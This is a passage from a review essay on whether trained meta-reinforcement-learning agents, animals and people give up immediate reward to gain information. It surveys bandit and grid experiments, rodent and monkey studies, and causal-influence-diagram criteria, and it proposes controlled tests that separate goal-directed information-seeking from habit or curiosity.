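One of the simulated tasks did include choices where an agent should give up immediate reward for information. A safe lever always gave 1, and a risky lever gave 4 with a probability of either 0.125 or 0.5, fixed for the block. The agent had to pull each lever five times before making 20 free choices. Suppose the risky lever gave a reward once in its five forced pulls, which happens in about a quarter of blocks if the two probabilities are equally common. Its expected reward is then about 0.95 per pull, so choosing it over the safe lever on the first free choice gives up about 0.05. That pull has a 24% chance of giving a reward, which would raise the lever's expected reward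 to about 1.45. The information is therefore worth about 2 over the remaining 19 pulls.

The researchers used this task to study dopamine and reported only how often the network chose the risky lever overall. Those averages cannot show whether the network made this small sacrifice, but its choices immediately after a single win in five would.

### Tests in mice and rats

The theory predicts that changes in the connections between neurons should matter mainly while an animal is learning how to learn, and that ongoing neural activity should matter once it has become an expert. *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues, 2023) tested this in mice that licked left or right for water. One side was more likely to give water, and the probabilities changed without a signal every 60 to 80 trials.

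The researchers used light to block a molecular process that neurons need to strengthen their connections. They did this in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, for three seconds after every choice. Over 30 sessions, five treated mice learned more slowly than five control mice to base their choices on recent rewards. The same treatment had no detectable effect on five mice that were already experts. But when the researchers silenced activity in this area before a choice, recent rewards largely stopped influencing that choice, and the mice fell back on a preference for one side.

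This is good causal evidence for separate slow and fast processes in one brain area, but weaker evidence for the rest of the theory. The treatment only delayed learning, other kinds of change in the connections may have continued, and the experiment did not test whether dopamine provides the training signal.

Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, stimulated or inhibited dopamine neurons in mice that had already mastered a two-step task. Rewards strongly affected the mice's next choices and their dopamine activity, but stimulating or inhibiting the neurons when the outcome arrived did not change the next choice. Stimulation immediately after the first action did make the mice more likely to repeat it, which shows that the stimulation could influence their choices.

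This fits the idea that fast learning happens through neural activity. At least in this task, it counts against one optional part of the 2018 theory, that dopamine may also carry information about recent rewards to the prefrontal network. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues reproduced their results with a different model, in which the cortex learns by predicting observations and only the basal ganglia, a group of deeper regions, learn from reward. VariBAD divides its learning in a similar way. Since the mice were already experts, the experiment could not show which signal had originally trained their prefrontal cortex. The 2018 paper proposed disrupting dopamine during early training, which would be a more direct test.

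In *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026) recorded activity in the prefrontal cortex of four rats as they learned a new rule. The rats looked for food in a maze with three patches, each with two feeding ports. If a rat went back and forth between the ports of one patch, the chance of food at a port fell by 80% with each return. Visiting another patch restored that chance.

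Early on, the rats mostly followed recent rewards. After several days, they often left the richest patch for a brief visit to a poorer one and then went back, even if the poorer patch had just given them food. In three of the four rats, recorded neural activity related to a patch's value also came to reset more strongly when the rat returned to the patch, before it found out whether there was food. This suggests that the rats had learned to expect the patch to have refilled. Sun and colleagues did not manipulate the neurons' connections, so the study supports the theory but does not test what caused the change.

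When a rat leaves a rich patch for a poorer one, the detour refills the rich patch, so the rat does better afterwards even if it learned nothing. This makes the detour easy to mistake for exploration. Hattori and colleagues' task has a similar problem because a reward stays at its port until the animal collects it. An animal can therefore switch to the side with the lower reward probability to collect a reward that is probably waiting there, rather than to gather information. Networks trained on that task learned to alternate between the sides, but the mice did not.

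## What the cases share, and whether paying is the signature

Most of the trained agents' apparent sacrifices for information could have another explanation, as could the rats' detours. The table lists what the agent gave up for information in each case, whether that loss counted in training, and what else could explain the result.

| Case | Reward given up | Counted in training | Response to price or horizon | Simpler explanation that remains |
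|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' arm 11 | 0.85 on the first pull | Yes | Not tested | Habit of starting with arm 11 |
| RL² on ordinary bandits | Small, not measured | Yes | Separate agents for each length | Greedy play, in short blocks |
| VariBAD's dark grid | None | Yes | Not tested | Fixed route in the first episode |
| DREAM's trip to the map | Step penalties | No | None, by design | Separate reward for useful information |
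| HyperX's hill | About 2, plus the chance of finding the treasure meanwhile | Yes | Not tested | Habit that began with bonuses |
| First-Explore's safe-arm bandit | About 5 in total | Not for the explore policy | Designer sets the amount of exploration | Separate policy trained to explore |
| RL² on the same bandit | Almost none | Yes | Stopped exploring when the safe arm paid more (separate agents) | Training removed exploration too early |
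| Rentschler and Roberts's bandit | Not measured | Varied | Little change without credit for later pulls | Greedy play |
| AdA | None seen | Yes | Same first attempt with one attempt or eight | One opening may be best at both horizons |
| LaMer in Minesweeper and WebShop | Some success on the first attempt | Yes | Not tested | Less practice at first attempts |
| Wu and colleagues' clue buyer | A charge for each clue | Yes | Changed with the horizon | Looking only two calls ahead |
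| Binz and Schulz's networks | Not measured | Yes | Changed with the horizon | Possibly separate networks for each length |
| People in the horizon task | About 8 points | Not applicable | Changed with the horizon | Overvaluing information explains part of the price |

Three of the trained agents clearly gave up reward that counted in their training: Wang and colleagues' agent, HyperX and the clue buyer. RL² must have done so too in the longer ordinary bandits, where it beat greedy play, but Duan and colleagues did not measure individual choices. Of these agents, only the clue buyer was tested by changing the horizon while keeping the evidence the same.

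All the agents trained on many tasks in which a certain kind of action revealed something useful, and each task lasted long enough for the agent to use what it learned. Temporary bonuses during training also helped two of them, Wang and colleagues' agent and HyperX.

### Why noise is a poor explanation for paying

An agent that chooses at random will sometimes pick an informative option with a lower reward, but it won't do so consistently. With eleven arms, uniform random choice picks arm 11 one time in eleven. An agent whose random choices favour arms with higher expected reward picks it even less often, because arm 11 has the lowest expected reward before the first pull. Wandering explains the behaviour no better, because a wandering agent gathers information on the way to something else and has no reason to keep going where the reward is lower.

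An agent that starts with arm 11 in nearly every block must therefore be responding to something about that arm, though not necessarily to the information it provides. *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity* (Kidd and Hayden, 2015) gives the example of a child who chooses a risky door over a safe one. An observer can't tell whether the child is curious or just likes risk. An agent might also prefer arm 11 because its payoff varies.

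A twelfth arm could separate these possibilities. It would give the same rewards as arm 11, equally often, but unrelated to the target. An agent attracted to variable rewards would choose the two arms equally often, while an agent seeking information would choose only arm 11. If an agent gave up reward to choose arm 11 but not to choose arm 12, neither noise nor a preference for risk would explain its choices. This is the best argument for treating giving up immediate reward as the signature of instrumental information-seeking.

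But an agent that habitually started with arm 11 would also ignore the twelfth arm, and so would an agent that valued information for its own sake.

### Paying for information that has no use

Lu and colleagues describe information in reinforcement learning as a means to reward, but animals and people often act as if it were valuable in itself.

In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) let two monkeys choose between two coloured targets. Whichever a monkey chose, it was equally likely to get a large drink of water (about 1 ml) or a tiny one (0.04 ml) a few seconds later. One colour was followed by a shape on the screen that showed which drink was coming, and the other by a random shape. Within days, one monkey chose the informative colour about 80% of the time, and the other monkey chose it nearly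 always.

The information might have helped the monkeys get ready to drink. In a second task, therefore, a reliable cue always appeared 1.5 seconds before the water, and the monkeys chose only whether to find out earlier. They still preferred to know sooner. When the experimenters swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched to the newly informative one, so a fixed preference for a colour cannot explain the result. In both tasks, the two colours led to the same amount of water on average, so the experiment shows that the monkeys preferred useless information, but not that they would give up water to get it.

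In 2015, Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin measured how much reward monkeys would give up to learn a gamble's result early. The monkeys chose between gambles that differed in the possible winnings and in whether a cue revealed the result in advance. The experimenters varied the winnings until a monkey was equally likely to choose either gamble. Kidd and Hayden report that the information was worth about 25% of the reward, and that the monkeys gave up more for it when the stakes were higher. A University of Rochester release compares the choice to buying a scratch card instead of a ticket for an evening draw, when neither pays out any sooner.

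Some birds give up much more reward. *On the value of advanced information about delayed rewards* describes a standard task in which the informative option leads to food 20% of the time and the uninformative one 50% of the time. Pigeons, starlings and rats, among other animals, have preferred the informative option in such tasks. *To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) reports that pigeons and starlings choose it even when it is five times less profitable. Rats stop choosing it when the loss becomes very large, and goldfish showed no preference for it.

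Animals have to learn these odds from experience, so they might misjudge what they are giving up, but experimenters can tell people directly what they would give up. *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Bennett, Bode and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments with 40 people in each. On every trial, a lottery paid 20 cents or nothing, with equal probability. While they waited for the result, participants watched five cards turn over. They could choose a set whose majority colour revealed the result or a set that revealed nothing, and they knew their choice could not affect the lottery.

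The informative set was free on some trials and cost 1, 3 or 5 cents on others. Only winners paid, so the average price was 5%, 15% or 25% of the expected winnings. In the first experiment, people chose the informative set on 44% of trials and gave up 2.87% of the money available. If all four prices were equally common, someone who always chose it would have given up about 11%. In the second experiment, which also varied how fast the cards turned over, people gave up 2.75%.

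Bennett and colleagues' simplest test of payment is weak, because it showed only that people chose the informative set more often than never when it cost money, and a few careless choices would be enough to produce that result. Their comparison of models is better evidence. A model in which people disliked waiting in uncertainty fitted 37 of the 40 people in the first experiment better than a model in which they valued only money. It also fitted better overall when the researchers left out the free trials. People's choices did not change reliably over the experiment's seven blocks, so they did not seem to be gradually learning that the information was useless.

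In a larger study, subjects gave up more reward for information. Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, tested 565 people and four monkeys on similar gambles. People gave up an average of 1 cent for advance information, or 17% of the average expected reward, and one monkey gave up 16%. People valued information about an uncertain result at 1.06 cents, but they also gave up 0.72 cents for a cue about a result that was already certain. The researchers suggest that some may have wanted confirmation that the money was coming. Only the difference, about a third of a cent, clearly depended on uncertainty.

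People will even accept pain for such information. In *When knowledge hurts*, participants agreed to a high level of pain in nearly half the trials to learn the result of a coin flip early.

People in Bennett and colleagues' study were less likely to choose the informative cards when they had to give up more reward for them. Blanchard and colleagues' monkeys were willing to give up more reward for information when the stakes were higher, and subjects in Bromberg-Martin and colleagues' study were willing to give up more when uncertainty was greater. An agent can therefore respond sensibly to the reward it must give up, the stakes and its uncertainty while seeking information it has no way to use. If a trained agent stopped seeking information when it had to give up too much reward, that would rule out a rigid habit but would not show that the information served a goal.

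### Seeking information for free

Giving up reward is not necessary either. VariBAD's agent searched its grid efficiently and then used what it found, without giving up any reward during the search. In Harlow's task, the first choice revealed everything the agent needed to know and had the same expected reward as any other. Tasks like these can't show whether an agent would give up reward for information, so making that the criterion would exclude some of the clearest examples of agents using what they learn.

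When searching for information doesn't reduce an agent's reward, we need other evidence that the search has a purpose, since the monkeys in the 2009 study also chose such information and could do nothing with it. The best evidence comes from a choice between useful and useless information when both leave the agent with the same immediate reward. DREAM had such a choice, and it rode the coloured buses and ignored the grey ones, whose destinations were just as uncertain. Its designers had built that preference into its training, but the same comparison would work for an agent trained only on task reward.

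### Four changes to one trained agent

A stronger test would change one aspect of the agent's situation at a time. The experimenter could increase the immediate reward the agent must give up to get the information, reduce the number of later choices, make the information unusable, or give it to the agent in advance.

In the game with the safe machine A and the uncertain machine B, trying B first gives up 2, and the answer adds 1.5 for each of the n pulls left afterwards. Suppose the agent also has to pay a fee for its first pull of B. An agent that places an extra value b on knowing the answer should accept any fee up to

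$$f^* = 1.5n - 2 + b$$

An agent that cares only about reward has b = 0. It should accept a fee of up to 4 with four pulls left and up to 1 with two pulls left. An agent that ignores later use and values the answer itself at 3 would accept a fee of up to 1 however many pulls are left. If the experimenter tested only games with two pulls left, the two agents would make the same choice at every fee.

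Real agents might combine the two motives. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* treats information as having a value that is added to an option's external reward, which is how b works here. For an agent with both motives, the highest fee it accepts would still rise by 1.5 with each extra pull, but from a higher starting point. Measuring that fee at several horizons would therefore show how much of it depends on later use of the information.

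The experimenter could make the information useless by announcing that all later pulls will be of machine A. The first pull of B would still reveal which version it is, but the agent couldn't use the answer. Replacing the answer with a random signal would be a worse test, because even an agent that valued information for its own sake would stop giving up reward for a signal that contained no information. An experimenter who gives the answer in advance should tell the agent that B is the bad version, because an agent that knows B is good has reason to pull it for the reward alone.

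| What drives the first pull of B | Higher fee | Fewer pulls left | Answer can't be used | Agent already knows B is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing the price against later use | Stops when the fee is too high | Accepts only lower fees, then stops | Stops | Stops |
| Valuing information for its own sake | Stops when the fee is too high | No change | No change | Stops |
| Fixed habit | No change | No change | No change | No change |
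| Habit of exploring only when many pulls remain | No change | Stops | No change | No change |
| Noise in choice | Gradually fewer tries | No change, unless noise depends on the horizon | No change | Fewer tries |

Only an agent that weighs the fee against how useful the information will be later should stop in all four cases. The third change matters most because it tests whether the agent is responding to that usefulness or to the number of pulls left. As in the horizon task, the experimenter should also hold some combinations back from training, in case the network has learned a separate response for each one. For example, the network could be trained with fees of 0, 2 and 4 and tested with a fee of 3.

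*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of tasks that would make the test easier to run. The agent earns a reward on every step but observes it only if it gives up a fixed amount of reward, so the experimenter can change that amount without changing anything else. In a bandit of this kind, an agent that doesn't observe its reward learns nothing from that pull and has one fewer pull left in which to use anything it learns later. An optimal agent should therefore observe its rewards for a while, then stop and never start again. It should also pull an arm that seems worse only when it will observe the result, whereas a wandering agent would break both rules.

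One of Krueger and colleagues' environments also contains useless information. The agent walks along a corridor that forks at the end. It has to walk the whole corridor whatever it does, so knowing the rewards there cannot change its route. The rewards in the last two states are the only ones it should give up reward to see. Krueger and colleagues tested algorithms they had designed by hand, so their results do not show whether training on reward would produce this selective behavior.

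Several of the experiments in the table made one or two of the four changes. Norman and Clune varied how much immediate reward an agent had to give up to explore, but trained separate agents for each amount. AdA's developers and Wu and colleagues each varied the horizon for a single agent, and only Wu and colleagues' transformer changed its behaviour. VariBAD's second episode comes closest to giving the agent the answer in advance, but the agent had found that answer itself.

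None of these experiments made all four changes to one agent. Wu and colleagues' transformer would be a good candidate, because its prompt already states the charges, the number of calls left and the starting probabilities. Editing these would raise the charges, shorten the horizon or make the answer almost certain from the start. Making an accurate clue useless would take more work, such as creating a version of the task in which someone else has already chosen the final answer.

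### When information can have value

Working out whether information is useful is easy with two machines but harder in a large environment. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal criterion for this, based on causal influence diagrams. These are graphs whose arrows show what affects what, with different kinds of node for chance events, decisions and rewards (called utilities). An arrow from a node into a decision means the agent knows that node's value when it chooses.

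To test whether a fact X has value for a decision D, one adds an arrow from X to D and compares the best achievable reward with and without it. X has value of information if

$$V^*(\mathcal{M}_{X \to D}) > V^*(\mathcal{M}_{X \not\to D})$$

where V* is the highest expected reward that any policy can reach in the model 𝓜. The definition covers only facts that the decision itself does not affect.

The graph alone can often show that X has no value, whatever the numbers. This happens when X tells the agent nothing more about any reward the decision can affect, given the decision and everything else the agent knows. Everitt and colleagues proved that no other test based only on the graph can rule out more cases. In their example, a program predicts students' grades. The quality of a student's high school affects grades in this example and gender doesn't, so knowing the school can improve the predictions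 but knowing the gender can't.

In the 2009 monkey task, no arrow leads from the choice of colour to the amount of water. The choice affects no reward, so knowing the amount in advance has no value under this criterion. In the game with machines A and B, the version of B affects what the next pull pays, so the graph allows the information to have value. But the graph would look the same if the good version of B paid only 4, which would make the information worthless, so the graph can't show how much the information is worth or whether it justifies the reward given up to get it.

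The criterion also covers only single decisions, while giving up reward for information and then using it takes at least two. Everitt and colleagues mention a standard solution, fixing the policy for the later decision and analysing the earlier one by itself. The result then depends on how good the later policy is. If that policy doesn't use the information, gathering it has no value, as with an untrained network in Norman and Clune's tasks.

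The four-change test has a counterpart in the same framework. Everitt and colleagues define a policy as responding to X if setting X to a different value would change the agent's decision in at least one situation. If every optimal policy responds to X, the task creates a "response incentive". A task can do this only if X can affect the decision through something useful that the agent observes. A network that cannot observe how many pulls are left, directly or indirectly, could never respond to that number, so failing the horizon test would not be evidence about what it had learned. A response incentive also describes only optimal policies, so it takes an experiment to find out whether a trained network responds.

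### A selected tendency or a calculation

An agent that passed the four-change test might still not work out the value of information each time it chose. Training could have given it a tendency that usually produces the right behaviour, because that tendency earned more reward.

The starlings show how such a tendency can go wrong. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, found that starlings strongly preferred the less rewarding option when information came just after the choice, but not when it came just before the outcome. They argue that the preference would maximise food if the birds could use the information, as a predator does when it gives up a chase it is sure to lose.

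We can see why from the numbers in the standard task. If a bird could leave as soon as it learned that no food was coming, the informative option would give food 20% of the time and make the bird wait ten seconds only on those occasions, which averages one meal per ten seconds of waiting. The other option would give food half the time but always take ten seconds, or one meal per twenty seconds. The informative option would be better as long as the bird could find its next opportunity within about three seconds. In the laboratory the bird can't leave early, but it may still prefer the informative option.

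Ajuwon and colleagues warn that other explanations are possible. A cue that signals food may become attractive in itself, so that animals seek good news and largely ignore bad news. Pigeons, for instance, do not seem motivated to get information that only identifies bad outcomes. The evidence for a general wish to reduce uncertainty is better in macaques.

Sensibly trading reward for information is weak evidence that an agent plans, because it does not need a complicated mechanism. On a new patch, the roundworm *C. elegans* searches nearby for about 15 minutes, then makes long, directed movements elsewhere. According to Kidd and Hayden, this strategy takes account of both expected food and information about food, and a circuit of three of the worm's 302 neurons could plausibly carry it out.

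The difference matters for the claim that training produces convergent drives. If a trained agent has only a selected tendency, the tasks it trained on determine how far its information-seeking extends. In a new situation, the agent might give up reward for information that does nothing for its goal, or overlook information it needs.

If the agent calculates the value of information, its behaviour should carry over to new goals and new sources of information. One could test this by giving an agent trained on DREAM's bus task a goal that only a grey bus can reach. The agent would begin to explore the grey buses if it worked out what it needed to know, but would keep riding the coloured ones if it had only learned a tendency to ride them.

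The two explanations can also both be true, because training may favour the calculation itself. Training on a wide enough range of goals would reward a network for working out which facts matter to the current goal, since no fixed list of facts would work for every goal. Wu and colleagues' transformer comes closest to this among the trained agents, but its goal was always to name a hidden target, so its response to the horizon does not show whether it would seek the right information for a different goal.
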